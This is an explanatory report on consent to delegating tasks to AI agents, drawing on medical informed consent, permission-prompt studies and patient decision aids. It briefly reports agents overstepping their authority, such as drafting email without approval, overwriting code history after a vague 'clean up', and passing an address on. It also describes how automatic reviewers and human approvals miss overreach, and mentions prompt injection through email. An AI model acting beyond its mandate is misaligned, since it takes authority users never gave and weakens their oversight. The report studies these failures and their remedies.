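# Teach-back, decision aids and layered disclosure as ways to make consent to AI delegation real

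## What would make consent to handing a task to an AI real?

Consent to AI delegation is the permission a person gives an AI system to act in their place, for instance to answer their email or spend their money. In medicine, where this kind of permission has a longer history, doctors need informed consent before they operate and researchers need it before they enrol someone in a trial. Many of the people who sign do not understand what they have agreed to, so clinicians and privacy researchers have tested ways to improve understanding before a person consents. Some of those methods may carry over to AI, though handing a task to software differs from agreeing to surgery in important ways.

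### Agents, principals and mandates

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) combined with ordinary software that lets it run outside tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, applied a stricter test, counting only products that work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, cope with vague instructions, and change things in the world as well as talk about them. The last condition separates agents from chatbots, because an agent can do damage directly, while a chatbot mostly does damage when somebody acts on what it wrote.

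The principal is the person who authorises an agent and for whom it acts. Delegation, or handover, means giving the agent authority to decide or act in the principal's place. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as more than splitting up work, because it transfers authority and responsibility along with the task. They connect it to what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts for you may have their own motives and may keep things from you. In their view, most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but an agent can still diligently pursue a badly specified goal.

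Principals also hand over more than they spell out. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out that people delegate in short, loose instructions ("fix a piece of code"), leaving the agent to interpret the request, choose the steps and decide what to report afterwards. They regard this discretion as unavoidable because an instruction that settled every detail would save no work. Mittal and colleagues also cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which the share of interactions where users delegated a whole task to its coding agent rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August.

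The mandate is what the agent is authorised to do, with what resources, within what limits and for how long. It can be quite exact. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, a user lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times, after which the permission expires automatically. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agents, adds that whoever delegates must be able to inspect what they are delegating. The record has to show what the person authorised and under what conditions, not just that a delegation took place.

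### The plumber's mandate

Suppose a self-employed plumber, who does the paperwork alone in the evenings, connects an AI assistant to the firm's mailbox, calendar and bank account. The plumber allows it to answer customer email, to book jobs, and to pay suppliers up to $500 per payment without asking.

The plumber is wrong to think that $500 is the most that could be lost, because the limit applies to each payment and the mandate has no daily limit. The assistant could make twenty payments of $490 in one day, $9,800 in all, and stay within the mandate. The mandate doesn't cap the number of payments either, so the total loss is limited only by what the bank will let out of the account.

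Several ordinary events could produce such a day. A supplier's billing system might send the same invoice repeatedly, or the assistant might split a large order for copper pipe into parts that each fall under the limit. A fraudster might also email instructions to the assistant. Michael and Roesner write that agents unavoidably conflate instructions and data, so text in an incoming email can affect the assistant as if the plumber had typed it. In each case, every payment would pass the only test the plumber set.

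Alice's limit is a hundred times the plumber's, but if the $50,000 is a total, she knows before she starts what her worst case is and when the arrangement ends, while the plumber knows neither. Some mistakes by the plumber's assistant would also be hard to undo, because it sends emails and makes payments. Tomašev and colleagues list sending an external email and executing a financial trade among irreversible tasks, and want tighter control over them than over tasks such as drafting an email.

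Nobody deceived the plumber. The words "per payment" were on the screen during set-up, and the plumber read them.

### The elements of informed consent

Informed consent is a voluntary authorisation by a capable person who has been told, and has understood, what is relevant. Writers on medical ethics commonly break it into five elements, which Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, review:

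- **Capacity** (they write "competence"): the person is able to understand and decide.
- **Disclosure**: someone has given the person the relevant information.
- **Understanding**: the person has taken it in.
- **Voluntariness**: nobody else controls the decision.
- **Authorisation**: the person actually gives permission, which is more than going along with a proposal.

The plumber is a competent adult, saw the limit on the screen, acted without pressure from anyone and switched the assistant on deliberately. Only understanding is missing. It is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a form or a settings page can document disclosure and authorisation without anyone checking what the person understood. *The Belmont Report*, the American statement of research ethics from the late 1970s, gives comprehension its own heading, separate from information.

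Doctors have been prone to the same oversight. Beauchamp and Faden report that when pollsters asked American physicians in 1982 what "informed consent" meant, only 26% mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and only 9% mentioned the patient making a choice. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things to the patient. Beauchamp and Faden trace part of the confusion to two meanings of the term. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. The second is whatever approval satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the correct form. The plumber's consent would very likely satisfy the institution's rules, but it is not an autonomous authorisation, which is the sense in which one can ask whether consent is real.

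Beauchamp and Faden warn that a demand for "full disclosure and complete understanding" would make informed consent impossible. Patients need to understand material information, meaning what a reasonable person would need in order to choose among the alternatives. By that measure, the plumber doesn't need to know how a language model works, but he does need to know that the $500 limit resets with every payment, since most people would want to know that before deciding. Beauchamp and Faden also accept that institutions may weigh understanding against cost and efficiency, and there is little reason to require the standard of consent used for surgery for a task such as sorting receipts.

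Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes trial participants who overlook that they may receive a placebo, or who assume that the trial is meant for their own medical good. If such errors survive repeated explanation, some writers hold that the consent fails because the participants did not autonomously authorise what was done. Others hold that it stands as long as the investigators treated people fairly, committed no fraud and gave them a proper opportunity to understand. The entry also describes a problem for the view that consent is only a guard against abuse. A doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk seems to have a duty to explain again, even when the original explanation was excellent and nobody suspects deceit.

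For delegation, the disagreement may be narrower than it looks. The encyclopedia counts Millum and Bromwich among those who think the validity of consent depends on the absence of fraud. Yet in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* they too maintain that a person must understand what she is authorising. The plumber's error is a failure of this understanding, because it is a mistake about which payments the permission covers. A person who makes it has a different mandate in mind from the one the assistant received. How much a person must understand beyond the terms of the mandate is a harder question, and the answer depends on how one tests for understanding.

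Consent to delegation also requires the principal to understand how far a mandate reaches, including into cases they did not picture. Consent to surgery usually does not require this. In the encyclopedia's formula, one party consents to another's doing a particular thing "under a certain description". A patient agrees to a described operation, and the permission ends once the surgeon has performed it. A mandate describes a whole class of actions, and the agent chooses among them later, when the principal is elsewhere. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to book a restaurant table and passes the user's address to the first restaurant. The booking fails and the agent moves on to another restaurant, but the first still has the address. The user agreed to "book a table" and probably pictured one restaurant.

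### Why understanding matters when the AI does what its principal wants

A good enough assistant would prevent many accidents, for example by noticing that twenty payments in a day are odd and asking about them. For small, reversible tasks, that may be all anyone needs, without further consent measures. But an assistant has to work out what its principal wants partly from the mandate, so if the mandate doesn't match what the principal meant, even a loyal assistant starts from the wrong evidence.

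People also care about the limits of the authority they grant, apart from the result. According to Mittal and colleagues' summary, *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that users who knew AI chatbots well but were new to agents often felt regret when an agent overstepped the authority they had intended to give, even when they rated the finished work a success. A principal who has misread the mandate is badly placed to recognise such overreach, or to distinguish it from something they did permit. Correcting mistakes afterwards is a weak substitute for understanding the mandate beforehand. Mittal and colleagues presented 73 experienced users with concrete scenarios, and the failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These ratings don't measure how many failures people miss, but they are a reason to doubt that people can rely on catching problems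 later.

Greater competence could even make matters worse. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which a robot's competence was the main reason they trusted it with tasks. From this, the paper raises the concern that people hand over authority because a system seems able, without attending to the scope of their consent. For example, a plumber whose assistant has handled invoices perfectly for three months has less and less reason to reopen the settings page.

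Control can shift to the assistant without any change to the settings. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), on AI support for managers' decisions, uses a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is actual control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever holds the information and takes the initiative. The plumber keeps the formal right to choose suppliers. But if the assistant compares the prices, drafts the orders and presents one option for approval, it has much of the real authority, and the plumber may be content with that.

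Satisfaction is poor evidence that a person is still in control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that users might come to hold distorted beliefs, or hand over judgements and actions that depended on their own values. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received higher approval than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues see a potential for harm in deference to an AI, especially without informed consent or adequate safeguards, but they do not treat it as harmful in itself.

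They link this to a larger argument by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) about how humanity as a whole could lose influence without any AI rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not, which puts pressure on everyone to hand over more. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people and institutions "following their local incentives" would be enough to bring this about, and that it could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

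The plumber is one of the people in that story. A rival's assistant answers customers within a minute and pays bills the same day, so the plumber gets an assistant too, and later widens its powers. Nobody seizes anything, and somebody consents to each step. Consent can act as a brake, since people can refuse or limit a handover, but only if they know what they are giving up. Consent based on a misunderstanding protects people little, because they never faced the choice they appear on paper to have made.

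Understanding alone would not be enough, though. Kulveit and colleagues describe a collective problem, in which a fully informed plumber might still hand over the accounts to avoid losing customers. Their proposed remedies include regulation, taxes on AI revenue, international coordination and tracking how much AI spends without supervision, a total to which the plumber's mandate would add a little. They do not oppose delegation as such, and suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests faithfully. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines their scenario alongside a related one and objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence gradually declines, though the plumber's $9,800 does not depend on whether that objection is right.

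### Five ways to improve understanding

The simplest remedy would be to have the assistant ask before every payment, but people who face too many prompts often grant more than they should, as Michael and Roesner note. The techniques from medicine and privacy research mostly aim to make a single authorisation better understood, or easier to revise:

- A decision aid states the decision, sets out the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people clarify what matters to them.
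- In teach-back, a person explains the matter in their own words, and whoever is informing them corrects what is wrong and asks again.
- Plainer forms give the same essential information in fewer and simpler words.
- A layered notice puts a short summary on top, with links to fuller detail underneath.
- Dynamic consent gives people a lasting interface in which they can review, change and withdraw permissions, so that the plumber could add a daily limit in the second week.

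## What do people do today when an AI agent asks for permission?

AI agents currently get authority in three ways. With per-action approval, the agent stops before a step and shows a prompt asking the principal to allow or deny it. With automatic review, a second AI model makes that decision and involves the principal rarely or never. With standing rules, the principal decides in advance what the agent may do, for instance by listing the folders it may open or setting a limit like the plumber's $500.

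Most products mix these methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written rules. It found none that used a model to check each action against the user's intent, but that count is already out of date. OpenAI added automatic review to its coding agent, Codex, that same month. In August, Anthropic made automatic review the default for most individual and team subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code, and in October it announced that most Claude apps would follow.

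### Frequent prompts or a hidden reviewer

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. For the most part, users could choose between a stream of prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that needed a permission, and users could not grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and used Gmail without asking.

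Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. A tag in the browser's log marked the step as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by cutting off Claude's access to the tool. A user who understood the label would still have been wrong about what Claude could do without asking, so better explanations only help if the settings work as labelled.

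The 21 research proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey focus more on reducing users' work. Six let users state rules in ordinary language, and five predict the rules from the user's request or the circumstances. Prediction requires the least work from users, but it bases the agent's permissions on a guess about what the user would have agreed to.

Automatic reviewers also have to guess what the user intends. Codex can act without approval inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. When it asks to act outside the sandbox, a second model decides by weighing the user's intent against the likely damage. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that sessions at OpenAI stop for a human about 200 times less often with this review than with manual approval.

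Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot sway its decision. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user had authorised, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Because such a reviewer has to infer what the user authorised from what they happened to type, a careless instruction can mislead it as well as the agent.

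### When people write their own rules

Standing rules might let people decide calmly in advance instead of being interrupted during the day. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the principal had asked for.

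The participants worked under three arrangements:

- **Per-action approval (34 people):** they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review (44 people):** a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules (35 people):** before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, namely spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

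The people who wrote standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. On average, 4.2 of the seven overreach actions went ahead under standing rules, compared with 2.8 under per-action approval and 3.2 under automatic review. Completion rates for the necessary actions stayed high in all three groups.

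The rules did not reliably save time either. They cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but writing them also took time, and the total time fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

The rules blocked so little mainly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most overreach therefore came back to them as a prompt, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, a human had approved 133 on the spot. Approval rates were higher in this group for every one of the seven actions:

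| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
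| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Yan points out that the categories were broad, which may partly explain why people chose "ask" so often. A rule against all spending would have blocked the insurance, but also the ride to the airport that the participant needed. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, because 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where every action was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing they needed. They couldn't have known that in advance, so keeping the decision open may have seemed reasonable. Yan describes a gap between having a preference and committing to it, and warns that "ask" can seem like a cautious middle option even though it blocks nothing.

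It is harder to explain why people who had chosen to be asked then approved so much. Selection accounts for some of it. In the rules group, participants saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask". Those most opposed to an assistant reading their messages had presumably chosen "never", which left a higher approval rate among the rest. But even if the 31 overreach actions blocked by "never" rules had produced prompts, and people had refused every one, the approval rate in this group would still have been 58%, against 40% in the group asked to approve each action.

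Tiredness is not an obvious explanation, since the people with rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything. Some participants went against answers they had given about similar actions before the simulated day. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never" and later faced a prompt for the matching overreach action, and in 24 of those cases the person approved it. They may have reconsidered for good reasons or given in to a request that sounded helpful. Yan's data do not show which.

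The experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing rules, because the three designs it compared also differed in when people decided and which prompts they saw. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar, and slightly larger, among the 94 participants from before that point. The exercise took about 11 minutes and put no real money or messages at risk. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

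### Approval fatigue

Programmers have had longer than most people to get used to permission prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. They found that practitioners learn what an agent does mostly from what they can inspect, such as changed files, logs and the reasoning it displays. Practitioners are much less sure how the agent decides when to ask permission, where their data goes, or what its helper agents do in the background. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, but 63% had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected.

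Among the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said.

As permission prompts pile up, people pay less attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline, and that designers should not treat it as a stable preference. Some proposed systems, however, learn from past approvals what to permit in future. A plumber who clicked "yes" to thirty supplier payments on a busy evening would train such a system to stop asking about such payments.

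Developers' own figures show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one in the prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

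Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than people working on their own files. The low stakes could explain why so few testers refused, but not the drop over the session, since the stakes were as low at the start as at the end.

Many users find ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A common rule allows every command that starts with "python", and Trębacz and colleagues found the same rule among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI. A Python program can do almost anything on a computer, so this rule permits nearly everything, even though it looks like permission to use one tool. Programmers may know this and accept the risk, in which case their consent would be better informed than the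 plumber's.

Prompts that people cannot interpret add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with agents and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, actions went through on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

People who turn off permission prompts may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. This works only if they recognise the problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing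 agents, participants ran tests and inspected results but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect.

### What an approval reveals about understanding

A 97% approval rate is, by itself, weak evidence that people approve requests carelessly. Most requests are harmless, so somebody who read and understood every one would still approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99%. Refusals are more informative. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Perhaps they find a plan easier to judge than a line of code, though they may also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way.

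Approving overreach doesn't prove misunderstanding either. Almost everyone in Yan's experiment approved the call to the airport. Some may have known that they hadn't asked for it and liked the idea, in which case their approval was real consent. Others may not have noticed that it went beyond the task, or may have wanted to finish. Yan asked participants to rate their own understanding but did not test it, so we can't tell these cases apart.

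Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They split 80 volunteers evenly among four versions of the approval prompt and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

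With a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests and scored 57% on comprehension. The most developed version repeated the user's original instruction and explained what the action would do in combination with earlier steps. With this version, people approved 24% of the unsafe requests and scored 82% on comprehension. They also approved fewer requests overall, 55% instead of 73%. A perfect reviewer would have approved half. The median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and people refused slightly more harmless requests.

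The groups were small, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Most of the improvement came from showing people the exact action, their original instruction and a record of earlier steps. The explanation improved on a plain log of the same facts by so little that the difference could be chance. Still, the results for the conventional prompt are a reason to be wary of ordinary approvals, because people approved nearly three-quarters of requests while getting more than two-fifths of the comprehension questions wrong.

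Even when someone fully understands a request, their approval covers only that one action. If the plumber's assistant had asked before each of its twenty payments, the plumber could have understood and approved every one without noticing what they added up to.

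## What do patient decision aids achieve, and what would one for delegation contain?

A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website for someone facing a medical choice with more than one reasonable answer, such as whether to have a joint replaced. Patients use it before seeing a clinician or together with one. Permission prompts cover one action at a time, so they never show a principal the alternatives to the arrangement as a whole. A decision aid for delegation would present those alternatives side by side before the handover, including the option to delegate nothing.

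### How the parts work

An aid starts by stating the decision, because a person can go along with a proposal without noticing that there was a choice. A screen that reads "connect your bank account" presents the handover to the plumber as already settled, with only the login left to provide.

The aid then presents the options together, with the benefits and harms of each. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published an account by the patient advocate Maureen Smith, whose husband had to choose between surgery and radiation for cancer. She recalled that each specialist talked only about their own treatment and that "no one put the options side by side" until the couple found a decision aid.

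Readers can use risk figures only if they can compare them. If one treatment causes a complication in 1 patient in 25 and another in 1 in 40, someone who notices mainly the larger number may think the second is riskier. Giving the risks as 40 and 25 in 1,000 over the same period spares readers the arithmetic. A careful aid also gives both the chance of a good outcome and the chance of a bad one. A conference abstract from the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) gives the example of a doctor who may sway a patient by choosing to mention either a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death.

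Even with good figures, a patient must still decide whether a longer life is worth more than a comfortable one. Decision aids help with this through values clarification, which *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) defines as sorting out what matters to a person for a given health decision. Some aids only encourage people to think about what matters to them. Others give them exercises, such as ranking the features of the options or dividing a fixed number of points among them. In multicriteria decision analysis, people rate how much each feature matters to them, and a simple model then calculates which option fits those ratings best.

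Witteman and colleagues found 33 articles on trials of values clarification exercises. People who did one made choices at odds with their values slightly less often, by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), than people who had no exercise or only encouragement to reflect. Multicriteria decision analysis did best. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) studied an exercise that adapts its questions to earlier answers. It improved the match between values and choice, but people felt no clearer about their values.

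### What the standards require

The person who writes a decision aid can bias it, so researchers, clinicians and patients drew up the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS). The collaboration behind the standards dates from 2003 (Stacey and Volk, 2021, *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*). *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, on which 202 people from 26 countries voted. This version has seven criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, ten essential criteria that reduce the risk of biased decisions, and 54 desirable ones.

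*International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria for patient decision aids. To qualify, an aid has to include "wait and see" or doing nothing among the options where that is relevant. Balance is essential, and the standards describe it as "neutral, unbiased, non-directive, complete". One of the desirable criteria is to check for balance by asking undecided patients whether the aid seemed balanced.

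The only requirement the standards set on the developer's interests is that an aid report, prominently and in plain language, who paid for its development. It is desirable, but not essential, that neither the funder nor the authors stand to gain or lose by the patient's choice. A drug company could therefore write an aid about its own drug and meet every essential criterion, provided the content was balanced and the company named itself as the funder. Washington State, which certifies decision aids, goes a little further. Its Health Care Authority's *Patient Decision Aid Certification Criteria* (2016) include whether authors or their affiliates stand to gain or lose by what patients choose.

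Many aids fail to disclose even their funding. Durand (2015) reports that only three of 30 aids from earlier trials met a proposed set of certification criteria, mostly because the rest omitted information such as an update policy or funding source. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* (2026) scored 51 aids on seven essential criteria. Of these aids, 96% presented benefits and harms in a balanced way, but only 76% reported their funding, and fewer than half met all seven criteria.

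### What the trials found

The main evidence comes from a Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 209 randomised trials, each comparing an aid with usual care. The trials included 107,698 participants and covered 71 health decisions.

| Outcome | Difference with an aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
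|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a knowledge test, out of 100 | 11.90 points higher | 10.60 to 13.19 higher | 107 |
| Accurate perception of risks | Risk ratio 1.94 | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 |
| Informed values-congruent choice | Risk ratio 1.75 | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | Risk ratio 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.02 points lower | 7.74 to 12.31 lower | 58 |
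| Regret about the decision, out of 100 | 1.23 points lower | 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher | 22 |
| Length of consultation, with the aid used in it | 1.5 minutes longer | 0.79 to 2.20 longer | 8 |

On a 20-question test, the gain in knowledge would be between two and three more right answers. A risk ratio is the share of people with some outcome, which can be a good one, in one group divided by the share in the other. An informed values-congruent choice is one made with adequate knowledge that matches the person's stated values. If 30 in 100 people made such a choice under usual care, a ratio of 1.75 would mean 52 or 53 in 100 did so with an aid, with a confidence interval of 43 to 64. If only 10 in 100 did so under usual care, the same ratio would mean just seven or eight more people. So a ratio of 1.75 doesn't mean that three-quarters of patients benefit, and many may still choose without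 adequate knowledge or against their values.

The reviewers rated the evidence on knowledge, risk perception and regret as high-certainty, and the evidence on values-congruent choice as moderate. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* explains that few of the trials measured whether choices matched values. Of the 209 trials, 34 had a high risk of bias on at least one point. Another 161 reported too little for the reviewers to judge whether participants or staff knew who had received an aid. This missing information matters most for answers about feelings, because people who know they received an aid may say they feel better informed, while scores on a knowledge test are harder to inflate this way.

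"Usual care" was also a weak comparison in some of these trials. It could mean general information, a leaflet on another topic, or nothing. People who read about their options will know more about them than people who don't, so part of the 11.90 points may be the effect of any decent information, whatever its format. Information alone may also explain part of the improvement in values-congruent choice, since a person can fail that measure just by not knowing the options. Witteman and colleagues' 4 points are probably a better guide to what the values exercise adds, because they come from trials that tested it separately from the rest of the aid.

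I would have expected people who choose in line with their values to regret it less, and they didn't.

 

Regret may depend more on how things turn out than on how well a person chose, or it may come after the trials' follow-up ended. In *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?*, Jordan (2024) notes that no study measured whether patients got the health outcomes they cared about, and that evidence on whether they stick with their choice is still inadequate.

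### Do aids change what people choose?

In the previous version of the review, by Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017), fewer people with decision aids chose major elective surgery over more conservative treatment (risk ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00), and fewer chose a blood test for prostate cancer (0.88). More people started a new diabetes medication (1.65), but this result came from only four trials with 447 participants. Aids made no difference to most other choices about tests and screening. The estimated effect on surgery was larger in the 2014 version of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (0.79).

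So aids don't always lead people to choose less treatment. Whether people choose more or less probably depends on what they wrongly believed beforehand, and we can't infer from these trials whether an aid would lead principals to delegate more or less to an AI.

The evidence has not changed much since the 2024 review's last search, in March 2022. *Piloting of a Decision Aid for Recurrent Tonsillitis* found no significant difference in how patients rated the quality of their decision, but with 38 patients it could easily have missed one. In *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for cancer trials up to November 2025 and described the effects of telephone, brochure and web delivery as inconsistent.

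### A decision aid for the plumber

An aid for the plumber could state the decision like this: who should pay the firm's suppliers over the next 30 days, and within what limits? Suppose the firm makes about 40 such payments a month. There are four options:

- **Keep the task:** the plumber makes every payment, and the assistant has no access to the bank account.
- **Approve each payment:** the assistant prepares payments and the plumber allows or denies each one.
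- **Bounded mandate:** the assistant pays suppliers on a fixed list, up to $500 per payment and $1,000 per day, and the permission expires after 30 days.
- **Full mandate:** the assistant pays whatever it judges to be due.

| | Keep the task | Approve each payment | Bounded mandate | Full mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most the assistant can pay in a day without asking | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | Whatever the bank allows |
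| Most it can pay in 30 days without asking | $0 | $0 | $30,000 | Whatever the bank allows |
| The plumber's time per month | From the plumber's own records | Roughly 11 to 22 minutes of approvals | Set-up and any later checks | Any later checks |
| Wrong payments per 1,000 | From past bank statements | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Chance that the plumber stops a wrong payment beforehand | Not known | Not known for invoices | None | None |
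| Chance of getting the money back | Depends on bank and supplier | Same | Same | Same |

The top two rows can be worked out from the terms of the mandate, without a trial or data from the developer. They would also have corrected the plumber's original mistake. They show a milder version of it in the bounded mandate, whose daily limit resets every morning and so allows $30,000 over the month. A plumber who sees that figure might ask for a monthly limit as well. The fixed list would stop payments to a stranger, provided nobody can change the account details on it, but it would not stop a supplier's system from billing twice.

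Other cells can use evidence from elsewhere. The 11 to 22 minutes come from multiplying 40 payments by the median decision times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The nearest figure for the chance of stopping a wrong payment comes from Yan's experiment, where people who approved each action separately let through 40% of overreach. But that overreach consisted of things like travel insurance, and a plumber may be much better at spotting a bad invoice, or much worse after a long day.

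The main gap is in error rates. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself. Even a published figure may not be enough to answer the plumber's question. To work out how many bad actions to expect from the 17% that Anthropic's reviewer missed, the plumber would also need to know how often the agent attempts them.

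The plumber could collect some of this evidence by approving each payment for three months and counting the mistakes. Suppose all 120 payments are correct. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^120, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.5%. Three months without a mistake are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 25 in 1,000. The estimate also assumes that the plumber noticed every error, that an update doesn't change the assistant, and that no fraudster targets the plumber after the three months.

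For these reasons, an aid should print "not known" in a cell rather than leave it blank, since a reader could take a blank to mean "no risk". IPDAS calls for probabilities only where reliable estimates exist, and its latest version moved the description of uncertainty from the essential criteria to the desirable ones. That may suit medicine, where trials often supply the numbers, but describing uncertainty should be essential in an aid for delegation. In an older version of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, aids that contained probabilities raised the share of people with accurate risk perceptions (risk ratio 1.6), but an aid for delegation can't be expected to do this for risks that no one has measured.

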